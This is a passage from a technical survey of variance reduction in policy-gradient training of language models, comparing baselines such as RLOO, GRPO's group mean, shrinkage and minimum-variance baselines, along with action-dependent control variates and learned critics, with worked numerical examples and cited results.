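Take one prompt and a baseline $b$ that is the same for all responses. Subtracting it changes the average update by $-\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$, which is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

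Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average update unchanged, because the response probabilities always sum to 1. The baseline can differ between prompts and change during training. It can even be random. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average update stays the same as long as each response's baseline is independent of that response. The average of the other responses' rewards therefore qualifies, unless those rewards depend on the response being scored. Subtracting a quantity that varies with the response can also cancel noise, but the trainer then has to add its average effect back.

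In the two-response example, with rewards of 10 and 9 and equal probabilities, subtracting 9.5 leaves advantages of $+0.5$ and $-0.5$. Multiplying these by their gradient factors of $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ gives 0.25 for both responses, which is the true gradient. The variance falls from 22.6 to zero, so a single sample gives the exact gradient.

A baseline can remove all the variance here only because there are two responses and one parameter. Even in this case, the best baseline depends on the policy. If the policy picks the better response with probability $p$, the gradient variance is $p(1-p)(10-p-b)^2$, so the best baseline is $10-p$. The mean reward is $9+p$, which equals the best baseline only when $p=0.5$.

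### Estimating the mean reward

Most trainers nevertheless aim for the mean reward $\mu$ that the policy earns on the prompt, because it is easy to estimate. If $\sigma^2$ is the reward spread on the prompt and the baseline is independent of the response, the average squared advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2]=\sigma^2+\mathbb{E}[(b-\mu)^2]$$

This is a rough guide to gradient variance because it ignores differences in the length of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ between responses. The first term is the same for every baseline, so a better baseline can reduce only the second, which is the error in estimating $\mu$.

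The choices that take the least compute are a running average of past rewards and the mean reward of the current batch. Both work with a single response per prompt, but they use the same number for easy and hard prompts. *BASIS* (2026) criticizes REINFORCE++, which uses the batch mean, for this. A second network can instead predict each prompt's mean reward, called a value estimate, but training that network takes extra compute and introduces its own errors. ReMax has the model write one extra response by always choosing the most likely next token, then uses that response's score as the baseline.

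With $G$ responses per prompt, the trainer can use RLOO's baseline, which for each response is the mean reward of the other $G-1$. This baseline estimates the prompt's true mean reward with a mean squared error of $\sigma^2/(G-1)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the prompt's rewards. Compared with subtracting the true mean, the error doubles the average squared advantage when $G=2$ but adds only 14% when $G=8$.

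Which estimate is better depends on how much prompts differ in difficulty. Imagine a large batch in which the policy solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The average squared advantages are:

| Baseline | 2 responses per prompt | 4 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Batch mean | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
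| Leave-one-out mean | 0.180 | 0.120 | 0.103 |
| Shrinkage (a blend of the two means) | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.102 |
| True mean for each prompt | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

If all prompts were equally difficult, the batch mean would match the true mean and beat leave-one-out at every group size.

In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared group and batch statistics on 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, using eight responses per prompt. Group statistics worked well with every reward scale they tried, while batch statistics gave steadier improvement when the rewards were large. Both versions also divided by a standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

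### The group mean and leave-one-out

GRPO and Dr. GRPO subtract the mean of the whole group, $\bar R$, which includes the reward of the response being scored. This breaks the independence that the proof needs. The damage is small, because the total reward of the group is $R_i+(G-1)b_i$, where $b_i$ is the leave-one-out baseline. Dividing by $G$ and subtracting from $R_i$ gives the identity that Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, state:

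$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i)$$

For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO's advantages are $1$, $-1/3$, $-1/3$ and $-1/3$. Subtracting the group mean instead gives $0.75$, $-0.25$, $-0.25$ and $-0.25$, each three quarters of the RLOO value. For a group of $G$ samples, subtracting the mean multiplies the average update by $(G-1)/G$ without changing its direction, and a slightly larger step size makes up for the difference.

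The identity holds for any rewards, but a single step size can correct the factor only if all groups are the same size. If a trainer discards responses and leaves groups of 2 and 16, the factors are 0.50 and 0.94, so prompts with groups of 2 count for about half as much as they should. Multiplying each advantage by $G/(G-1)$ fixes this.

### Shrinkage baselines

The leave-one-out mean is noisy in small groups, and the batch mean is wrong for any prompt that is easier or harder than average. Zeng and colleagues blend the two:

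$$b_i=(1-\lambda)\,(\text{leave-one-out group mean})+\lambda\,(\text{mean of the other prompts})$$

The idea comes from the statistician Charles Stein, who showed in the 1950s that when one estimates three or more means together, pulling each estimate towards a common value can reduce the total error, even if the quantities have nothing to do with each other. His proof assumed normally distributed data, which right-or-wrong rewards are not, so Zeng and colleagues derived the best blend without that assumption. For a batch of $n$ prompts, it is

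$$\lambda^*=\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{s+v}$$

where $v$ is the average reward spread divided by $G-1$, and $s$ is the variance of the true mean rewards across prompts. In the mixed batch above, $\lambda^*$ is about 0.36 with two responses per prompt and 0.07 with eight. The trainer estimates $v$ and $s$ from the other prompts in the batch, so the baseline stays independent of the response and the average update doesn't change. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) arrived at a very similar blend.

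In their widest comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics problems, five times per setting. Shrinkage reached 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9% accuracy with two, four and eight responses per prompt, compared with 54.8%, 56.5% and 58.3% for the best of the five other baselines in each case. Shrinkage also beat RLOO when a reward model supplied the scores, raising the win rate on one set of hard user requests from 55.3% to 56.7%.

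They also report that the shrinkage baseline gave 11%, 17%, 32% and 67% lower gradient variance than RLOO in four training runs. The largest reduction is hard to attribute to the baseline alone, because by the approximation above, even a perfect estimate of the mean would reduce RLOO's variance by only half with two responses per prompt and by a quarter with four. Each method trained its own policy, so some of the difference probably comes from differences between the policies. A fairer test compared the baselines on the same saved checkpoints, and the shrinkage baseline still gave updates closer to the true gradient.

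### The minimum-variance baseline

The mean reward would be the best baseline if all responses had equally long gradients. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* calls it optimal without this condition. To find the true optimum, write $s(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The variance of a one-sample estimate is $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2\|s\|^2]-\|\nabla_\theta J\|^2$, and the second term doesn't depend on $b$. Setting the derivative of the first term to zero gives

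$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}$$

The variance-minimizing baseline $b^*$ is a weighted average of the rewards in which responses with longer gradients count more, because they contribute more noise. In the two-response example with $p=0.9$, the gradient factor is 0.1 for the better response and $-0.9$ for the worse one. The squared length is therefore 81 times as large for the worse response, which pulls $b^*$ down to 9.1, below the mean reward of 9.9. Subtracting the mean still removes most of the variance, reducing it from 7.45 to 0.058.

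Computing $b^*$ exactly requires the gradient of each response separately, which takes too much computation for a large model. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the squared gradient length with the number of tokens, on the assumption that every token contributes about equally. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, this method, OPO, scored 68.5% and GRPO scored 68.0%. On the 2025 AIME, OPO scored 50.0% and GRPO scored 50.2%. These differences are small, and they don't isolate the effect of the baseline, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation.

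Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, found that length is a poor stand-in. Responses of the same length had very different gradient lengths, and within a group the longer responses could have the shorter gradients. They estimate each token's contribution from the probabilities that the model has already computed:

$$\hat w_t=1-2\,\pi_\theta(y_t)+\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v)^2$$

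The sum runs over all possible tokens $v$ at that position. When the model is almost certain of the token it writes, $\hat w_t$ is close to zero. Their method also uses a separate baseline at each position in the text, weighting each response by the total of $\hat w_t$ up to that point. The best scores that each method reached during training were:

| Method | Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B with Python, AIME 2024 |
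|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.3 | 90.5 | 27.6 |
| RLOO | 24.4 | 90.6 | 25.0 |
| Length-weighted baseline (OPO) | 27.3 | 93.3 | 29.9 |
| Minimum-variance baseline, estimated from $\hat w_t$ | 30.1 | 90.8 | 30.6 |
| Separate baseline at each position | 30.3 | 93.4 | 41.5 |

Much of the benefit came from stability. The position-by-position baseline kept training steady, while several of the other runs collapsed after a sudden jump in gradient size. With groups of 4, it performed about as well as with groups of 32 and used about two thirds fewer tokens. But judging a method by its best score over a whole run favours methods that happen to peak high. The estimated minimum-variance baseline also barely improved on RLOO on MATH-500.

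Weighted baselines can also bias the direction of the average update, which the plain group mean does not. As implemented, both methods include the response's own reward in its baseline. If response $i$ has a share $w_i$ of the total weight, its advantage is $(1-w_i)$ times what it would be with the response left out. With length weights, a response that contains half the group's tokens has its advantage halved, while seven equally long responses that share the other half each lose only 7%. Because this factor differs between responses, the average update does not point exactly along the true gradient. Computing the weighted average from only the other responses removes the bias and adds almost no computation.

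### When equal noise gives different results

Chung and colleagues' experiment with two equally noisy baselines showed that gradient variance doesn't determine where training ends up. The two-response example shows why. Baselines of 0 and 19 are equally far from 9.5, the best baseline at $p=0.5$. With a baseline of 0, the estimates are 5 for the better response and $-4.5$ for the worse one, as before. With a baseline of 19, they are $-4.5$ for the better response and 5 for the worse one. Each response is sampled half the time, so the first update has the same distribution with either baseline.

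The difference appears later. Say that bad luck has reduced the probability of the better response to 1%:

| Baseline | 99% of samples (worse response) | 1% of samples (better response) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-0.09$ | $+9.90$ | $+0.0099$ |
| 19 | $+0.10$ | $-8.91$ | $+0.0099$ |

With the low baseline, nearly every sample makes the mistake slightly worse, and the policy recovers only when it samples the better response. Nearly every sample moves the policy back towards that response when the baseline is high. Chung and colleagues call updates with the low baseline *committal*, because sampling a response tends to make it more likely whatever its quality. In a *non-committal* update, sampling a response tends to make it less likely, so the policy keeps sampling other responses.

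The three actions in the toy problem had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The initial policy chose the best action only 0.6% of the time and the worst 88% of the time. Natural policy gradient changes the sampled action's parameter by $\alpha(R-b)/\pi(y)$, so sampling a rare action causes a large change. The two equally noisy baselines were 0.5 above and 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also settled on an inferior action.

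The minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, the reward of the second-best action. Sampling that action then makes it more likely, and the policy may settle on it before it has tried the best action often enough. With any baseline between 0.7 and 1, every sample helps, because sampling the best action makes it more likely and sampling either of the others makes that one less likely. Chung and colleagues proved that on this problem a policy trained with the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of failing to find the best action, while one trained with a noisier baseline finds it with certainty.

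The same researchers found that very high baselines add enough variance to hurt performance. They also found that baselines differ less when step sizes are small or the initial policy is favourable. The minimum-variance baseline did very well when all three actions started out equally likely.

### Why the mean reward is a safe baseline

In those experiments, every run that subtracted the policy's mean reward reached the best action, though slowly. Mei and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* that this baseline limits how aggressively the policy commits to an action. Lower variance can't be the reason it works, because the variance of natural policy gradient grows without limit as the policy becomes certain, with or without the baseline.

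Suppose the policy keeps sampling the same inferior action. If rewards are positive and there is no baseline, each sample raises that action's parameter by at least a fixed amount, so the probability of choosing any other action falls exponentially. If the baseline is the mean reward, the action's advantage shrinks as the action becomes more likely, because the mean approaches the action's own reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the advantage is at most the probability of choosing another action, so that probability falls no faster than in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps.

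This rate is just slow enough to keep the policy from settling on one action forever. If the chance of trying another action at step $t$ is $1/t$, the policy is certain to try one eventually, but if the chance is $1/t^2$ from the second step on, there is a 50% probability that it never does. Mei and colleagues use this slow decay to prove that, with suitable step sizes, natural policy gradient with the mean reward as its baseline always reaches the best action.

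The policy is guaranteed to converge to the best action, but this can take a long time. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the policy started with an 88% probability of choosing the second-best action, whose average reward was 0.95 compared with 0.97 for the best. It took about eight million updates to move away from that action. The proof also uses the true mean reward, which people training language models can only estimate.

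### How far this applies to language models

These results come from small problems in which the policy takes one sample per update and divides each step by the action's probability. Language models usually train with ordinary gradients. Chung and colleagues proved that with ordinary gradients, a policy with two actions reaches the better one whatever the baseline, though perhaps very slowly. In a grid world where an agent looks for the best of three goals, they found that higher baselines kept a policy trained with ordinary gradients more varied but lowered its rewards.

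Averaging many responses per update also weakens the effect, because it shrinks the random part of the step without changing the average part. A typical batch may contain a thousand responses, though often only eight of them answer the same prompt. Optimizers that adapt the step size for each parameter may reduce the effect further. In *Zero Collapse* (2026), a study of tasks where the reward drops suddenly to zero, a baseline prevented repeated collapses under plain gradient steps but made much less difference with adaptive ones.

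Subtracting the group mean prevents committal updates that reinforce every sampled action, because a group's advantages sum to zero. An update can still favor a suboptimal action if the group doesn't contain the best one. With the initial policy from the three-action problem, only about 5% of groups of eight would contain the best action. In most of the others, the second-best action would be the best one present and would receive a positive advantage.

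The most direct evidence from language models comes from Wu, Huang and colleagues' *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025). They replaced the group-mean baseline with a quantile, which is always 0 or 1 for right-or-wrong rewards. The baseline is 0 on hard prompts, so the update only reinforces correct answers, and 1 on easy prompts, so the update only penalizes wrong ones. They report that lower baselines make the model's outputs less varied and higher ones make them more varied, as expected from the bandit results.

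Their proof of this effect is less convincing. It uses an update in which each response's log-probability changes in proportion to $\pi(y)(R-b)$, which leaves out a term of the exact gradient that cancels $b$. As argued at the start of this section, an independent baseline cannot affect how varied the outputs are after a small average step, so the effect they observed must come from something else, such as sampling noise, clipping, or the fact that the quantile depends on the response's own reward.

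### When the responses come from an older policy

The proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged also assumes that the responses come from the policy being updated. People training models often violate this assumption to save computation, by making several updates with the same responses or by generating responses with a slightly older copy of the model.

Suppose two responses with rewards of 10 and 9 come from a policy that chose each half the time, and the current policy picks the better one 60% of the time. Without a baseline, the average update is $0.5\times10\times0.4-0.5\times9\times0.6=-0.7$, which moves the current policy towards the worse response. A baseline of 9.5 changes the update to $+0.25$, close to the true gradient of 0.24, and a baseline of 11 changes it to $+0.4$. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general,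 a positive baseline pushes the current policy away from the one that produced the responses, and a negative baseline pulls it closer.

Weighting each response by the ratio of its current probability to its old probability makes the proof hold again. However, long responses can have extreme ratios, and limiting those ratios brings back some of the error.

The mean reward of the samples can also be a bad baseline. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes training on samples chosen because they were likely to be bad. When the baseline was the mean reward of those samples, training reinforced outputs that were bad but not the worst. A higher baseline helped, and the researchers suggest using the mean reward of the policy's ordinary outputs.

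### Which baseline to use

For fresh responses, the number of responses per prompt settles most of the choice:

| Situation | Baseline | Effect on the average update |
|---|---|---|
| One response per prompt, similar difficulty | Running average or batch mean | None, or a negligible change in size |
| One response per prompt, varied difficulty | Value estimate | None, if it depends only on the prompt |
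| Two to four responses per prompt | Shrinkage | None |
| Eight or more responses per prompt | Leave-one-out mean | None |
| Eight or more, groups of equal size | Group mean | Shrinks it by $(G-1)/G$ |
| Long responses with unstable gradients | Weighted average, leaving out the response itself | None |
| Outputs becoming too uniform or too random | Quantile | Can change its direction |

If training keeps settling on mediocre answers, a somewhat higher baseline is worth testing. It may well increase gradient variance, so the trainer should judge it by the final reward and the variety of the responses instead.

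A baseline that is the same for every response to a prompt can't create ties, since a one-point difference in reward remains a one-point difference in advantage. But it does remove the overall level of the scores, so two responses that score 0.1 and 0.2 get the same advantages as two that score 0.9 and 1.0. This doesn't degrade the training signal when the responses are newly sampled. A trainer who plans to reuse them later should store the original scores, since the best baseline may be different by then.

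## Control variates and learned value estimates

A baseline is the simplest *control variate*, a quantity with a known average that a trainer subtracts from an estimate to cancel noise. More elaborate control variates also use the policy's actions, so they can cancel noise that a baseline leaves behind. But if the trainer uses the wrong average, or replaces part of the reward with a prediction, the average update changes.

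### How much noise a control variate cancels

Suppose a trainer wants the mean of a noisy quantity $X$ and can also measure a second quantity $Y$ whose mean it knows. If $X$ tends to be high when $Y$ is high, the trainer can use $Y$ to correct $X$:

$$X'=X-\alpha\,(Y-\mathbb{E}[Y])$$

The subtracted term averages to zero, so $X'$ has the same mean as $X$ for any fixed coefficient $\alpha$. Its variance is $\mathrm{Var}(X)-2\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)+\alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives the best coefficient and the lowest variance:

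$$\alpha^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(X')=(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between $X$ and $Y$. A correlation of 0.5 removes 25% of the variance, 0.9 removes 81%, and 0.99 removes 98%. So with a correlation of 0.9, the trainer needs about a fifth as many samples.

*Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods* (Cheng, Yan and Boots, 2019) suggests setting the coefficient to 1 when there is too little data to estimate $\alpha^*$. If $X$ and $Y$ have equal variance, this multiplies the variance by $2(1-\rho)$. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance still falls by 80%, but with a correlation of 0.3 it rises by 40%.

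With a baseline, $Y$ is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which has a mean of zero, and the coefficient is the baseline $b$. With one parameter, the formula for $\alpha^*$ gives the minimum-variance baseline from the previous section. That baseline removed all the variance in the two-response example because $X$ and $Y$ each took only two values, which made them perfectly correlated.

### Predicting the reward of each action

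In a task with several steps, the *state* is the situation before a step and the *action* is what the policy does next. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. A baseline can depend on the state but not on the action. An action-dependent control variate $\phi(s,a)$ can depend on both, so it can predict how well each action will turn out. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting estimator as

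$$\hat g=\big(\hat A-\phi(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\phi(s,a)\big]$$

where $\hat A$ is the sampled estimate of how good the action was. The last term is a correction that adds back what the subtraction removes on average.

In the two-response example, suppose $\phi$ predicts 9.8 for the better response, whose true reward is 10, and 9.1 for the worse one, whose true reward is 9. Subtracting the predictions leaves rewards of 0.2 and $-0.1$, which give gradient estimates of 0.1 and 0.05, with an average of 0.075. The correction is $0.25\times(9.8-9.1)=0.175$, and the two add up to the true gradient of 0.25. Without the correction, the average update would be 70% too small, and with perfect predictions it would be zero.

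Computing the correction requires a prediction for every possible action. This is easy when there are only a few actions but harder when actions are continuous, such as the forces at a robot's joints. For continuous actions, researchers either made $\phi$ a linear function of the action or estimated the correction by sampling.

### Testing the reported savings

Several papers from 2017 and 2018 reported that action-dependent control variates made simulated robots learn much faster. Tucker and colleagues tested the usual explanation, lower variance without bias, by splitting the gradient variance into three parts:

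$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)=\Sigma_s+\Sigma_a+\Sigma_\tau$$

| Part | Source of the randomness | Effect of a perfect $\phi(s,a)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\Sigma_s$ | Which states the policy visits | None |
| $\Sigma_a$ | Which action it samples in a state | Removes it |
| $\Sigma_\tau$ | Everything that happens after the action | None |

A state-dependent baseline already removes much of $\Sigma_a$. An action-dependent control variate can remove only the rest, so it is worthwhile only if that remainder is large compared with $\Sigma_s+\Sigma_\tau$.

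They first measured the parts on a point mass moving in two dimensions for 100 steps, a problem simple enough for nearly exact calculation. Without a baseline, $\Sigma_a$ was by far the largest part. With a baseline, the remaining $\Sigma_a$ was much smaller than $\Sigma_\tau$, so even a perfect action-dependent control variate would have reduced the total variance only a little.

The same was true of a simulated humanoid when they judged actions by the full sampled return, the total reward that followed. When they instead used generalized advantage estimation, a method described below that shrinks $\Sigma_\tau$, a perfect action-dependent control variate would have helped, but a learned one gave about the same variance as a learned state-dependent baseline. Both learned versions left far more variance than their exact counterparts. The neural networks' prediction errors affected the variance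 much more than whether the predictions depended on the action.

To find out why the earlier papers had nevertheless reported gains, Tucker and colleagues read the code for three of the methods.

The code for the first, Q-Prop, divided the sampled term by its standard deviation but not the correction. In the two-response example, the leftover rewards of 0.2 and $-0.1$ have a standard deviation of 0.15. Dividing by it raises the average of the sampled term from 0.075 to 0.5, while the correction stays at 0.175, so the sampled term supplies 74% of the update instead of the correct 30%. With many parameters, the two terms usually point in different directions, so the wrong weights turn the update away from the true gradient. On the robot tasks, the biased version of Q-Prop beat TRPO, a standard method without the control variate, but Q-Prop did no better than TRPO when Tucker and colleagues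 divided both terms.

The original paper on the second method, Stein control variates, reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude. But the comparison method had a poorly trained value function, and adding an ordinary state-dependent baseline reduced the variance about as much. The code also fitted the control variate to a batch of data and then used it on the same batch. A flexible enough network can memorize the returns in the batch, which leaves no learning signal. Without this reuse, action-dependent and state-dependent versions performed equally well. The biased version did best on the humanoid but was unstable on another robot.

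The code for LAX, the third, measured the variance of an estimator that neither LAX nor its comparison method used. It also gave the two methods different advantage estimators. With both errors corrected, LAX showed no improvement on the control task that Tucker and colleagues tested.

So the bias caused at least some of the gains. Relying on it is still risky, because its size depended on incidental details of the code and its effect varied by task. The results also don't rule out action-dependent control variates on other tasks. Tucker and colleagues expect them to be more useful where a single action can decide the outcome, such as a step off a cliff. An agent's choice of which file to patch may be closer to that case than a humanoid's next movement.

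Most value networks ignored how much time was left in an episode, although little reward remains to collect near the end. Tucker and colleagues improved the value function by having the network predict an average reward per step, multiplying it by the discounted time remaining, and adding a learned offset. This beat the other methods on all three robots they tried, without adding bias.

### Later actions and separate parameters

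Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce $\Sigma_\tau$ instead. If the policy happens to sample a good action at step 50, the return goes up, and so does the credit given to step 3. Their control variate removes this luck. For every later step, it subtracts the difference between the sampled action's predicted return and the average prediction over all actions in that state. That average is weighted by the policy's known action probabilities, so the difference averages to zero.

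The method cannot remove variance caused by randomness in the environment, because the trainer doesn't know the environment's transition probabilities. But a language model that writes without outside tools has no such randomness, since adding a token to a text always gives the same new text. In that case, the method would eliminate both $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_\tau$ if its predictions were perfect.

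On a cart-pole balancing task, the policy learned faster than with state-dependent or action-dependent control variates, and the gap widened as the task got longer. However, the value estimates came from abundant data generated by an approximate simulator. The advantage would probably be smaller with the inaccurate estimates common in language model training.

In *Coordinate-wise Control Variates for Deep Policy Gradients*, Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2021) gave each parameter its own baseline. The minimum-variance baseline weights rewards by the squared length of the whole gradient, but a response can have a large effect on one parameter and almost none on another. The best baseline for parameter $\theta_j$ uses only that parameter's derivative:

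$$c_j^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\partial_{\theta_j}\log\pi_\theta)^2\,R\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(\partial_{\theta_j}\log\pi_\theta)^2\big]}$$

They measured the gradient variance of one fixed policy for a simulated walking robot:

| Control variate | Gradient variance |
|---|---|
| None | 33,355 |
| Value function learned during training | 34.8 |
| Value function refitted to new data | 22.3 |
| One minimum-variance baseline | 21.9 |
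| One baseline per network layer | 21.4 |
| One baseline per parameter | 21.3 |

Almost all the reduction in variance came from having any baseline, and most of the rest came from refitting it. Using a separate baseline for every parameter reduced the variance by only another 5%. Yet across seven robot tasks, separate baselines raised the final return by an average of 27% over the ordinary value function. The 5% reduction seems too small to explain this. Zhong and colleagues tuned two extra settings for each task, which may account for part of the gain, and a baseline can also change learning in ways that its effect on variance doesn't predict. The method needs a baseline network with as many outputs as the policy has parameters, which rules it out for a model with billions of parameters. One baseline per layer would be more practical.

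### One score for a long response

A single score for a long response adds noise because it applies equally to every part. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training assigns credit, points out that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a solution starts well and goes wrong halfway, the good steps receive the same penalty as the mistake.

The trainer can reduce this noise with a *critic*, a network that predicts the final reward from the text so far. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older and widely used method, trains one alongside the policy. It usually turns the predictions into advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analysed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. If $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction before step $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward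 at that step, then

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of distant rewards. For responses with one final score, trainers usually set $\gamma$ to 1, so $\delta_t$ is the change in predicted reward caused by step $t$. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the advantage also depends on later changes.

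Take a solution with three steps, where a correct answer earns 1. An accurate critic puts the chance of success at 0.5 before the first step, at 0.8 after a good first step, and at 0.2 after a mistake in the second. The final answer is wrong, so the reward is 0. The changes are $+0.3$, $-0.6$ and $-0.2$, which give these advantages:

| Method | Good first step | Mistake | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
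| One score per response, baseline 0.5 | $-0.5$ | $-0.5$ | $-0.5$ |
| GAE, $\lambda=1$ | $-0.5$ | $-0.8$ | $-0.2$ |
| GAE, $\lambda=0.5$ | $-0.05$ | $-0.7$ | $-0.2$ |
| GAE, $\lambda=0$ | $+0.3$ | $-0.6$ | $-0.2$ |

At $\lambda=1$, the changes add up to the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. The critic is then only a baseline, so the average update is correct even if the critic's predictions are bad, as long as they don't depend on what comes next. The good first step is penalized here because this response failed, but 80% of responses that begin with that step succeed and give it an advantage of $+0.5$. Its average advantage is therefore $+0.3$, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

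At $\lambda=0$, the first step gets $+0.3$ every time, with no noise from later steps. The advantage depends entirely on the critic's predictions before and after the step, so an error in the later prediction biases the update. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance, because more samples do not remove it and it can lead training to a poor solution. Values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 give less noise than $\lambda=1$ but allow some bias.

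In long responses, even a $\lambda$ close to 1 makes the update depend heavily on the critic. With $\lambda=0.95$, the last change has a weight of only 0.6% in the update for a token 100 places earlier.

### When a critic blurs two behaviours

Suppose a coding agent reproduces a bug before patching it half the time and patches it straight away the other half. It succeeds 90% of the time when it reproduces the bug first and 30% of the time when it doesn't, so its chance of success before choosing is 0.6. If the critic predicts 0.6 both before the choice and after either option, both options get an advantage of zero at $\lambda=0$. Although their average rewards are clearly different, their advantages will stay the same however many samples are collected.

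At $\lambda=1$, the same critic gives them average advantages of $+0.3$ and $-0.3$, a gap of 0.6. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the gap depends on how soon the critic's predictions diverge. If they become accurate 50 tokens later and $\lambda$ is 0.95, the gap is about 0.05.

Critics in current training make errors like this. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance of success at nine points in each response by sampling 128 continuations from each point. In one response, a false claim that an equation had only one solution lowered the chance of success by 0.992, but PPO's critic predicted a rise of 0.036. Across all responses, the critic predicted the direction of change no better than chance. It was correct 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. *OPPO* (2026) cites an earlier finding that PPO's critic barely beats a random baseline on long reasoning.

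Larger critics don't seem to predict success more accurately. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, with ten runs at each size. They found that the errors were about the same at every size but varied sharply between runs. They suggest that predicting success can require working through the problem, which a network cannot always do when it outputs a number immediately.

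The trainer could sample continuations instead of using a critic. This gives unbiased estimates but takes a lot of compute. *TPPO* used about 5.9 million continuations for its measurements on about 5,100 responses.

### Critics compared with a single score

Wang and colleagues also designed a better critic. By Bayes' rule, if a token is three times as likely in responses that go on to succeed as in those that go on to fail, writing it triples the odds of success, which would raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.75. Their critic outputs a number for each position, adds these numbers to get the log-odds of success, and converts the total to a probability. It trains on the final scores alone, with no labels for individual steps.

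They compared it with an ordinary PPO critic and with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks and on three benchmarks outside the training domain:

| Method | 4B model, mathematics | 4B model, other | 8B model, mathematics | 8B model, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (one advantage per response) | 35.4 | 65.6 | 38.5 | 65.2 |
| PPO (ordinary critic) | 34.6 | 62.8 | 37.5 | 67.6 |
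| TPPO (cumulative critic) | 41.6 | 66.9 | 45.9 | 69.7 |

In mathematics, training with the ordinary critic did slightly worse than training without a critic, while training with the new one beat GRPO by 6.2 and 7.4 points. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so credit assignment is not the only difference between the new method and GRPO.

The new critic probably helped mostly by being a better baseline at each point in the response, and less by improving credit for individual steps. When Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of critic on the same fixed policy with the same loss, the new one predicted the direction of change correctly only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the ordinary one. But its estimates of the overall chance of success were more accurate, and during training the signs of its advantages agreed with the sampling-based reference 15 to 20 percentage points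 more often than PPO's did.

Shan and colleagues had the critic write out its reasoning before rating the chance of success from 0 to 10. On six mathematics benchmarks, methods with a critic learned from fewer samples than methods without one, and the reasoning critic eventually did better than the ordinary one. The reasoning critic needs some information about the policy it is judging. Without this information, GPT-5 predicted success poorly, even though it was a stronger model than the policy.

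### An exact control variate for distillation

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and a teacher model assigns a probability to each token the student chose. The reward for a token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, so the student learns to write what the teacher would. Here the trainer doesn't need to learn the value estimate. Both models output a probability for every possible next token, so the average reward at each position follows directly:

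$$V(s_t)=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(a\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)}=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T\big)$$

The teacher's probabilities are $\pi_T$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. *KL for a KL* (Oh, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this value as the baseline.

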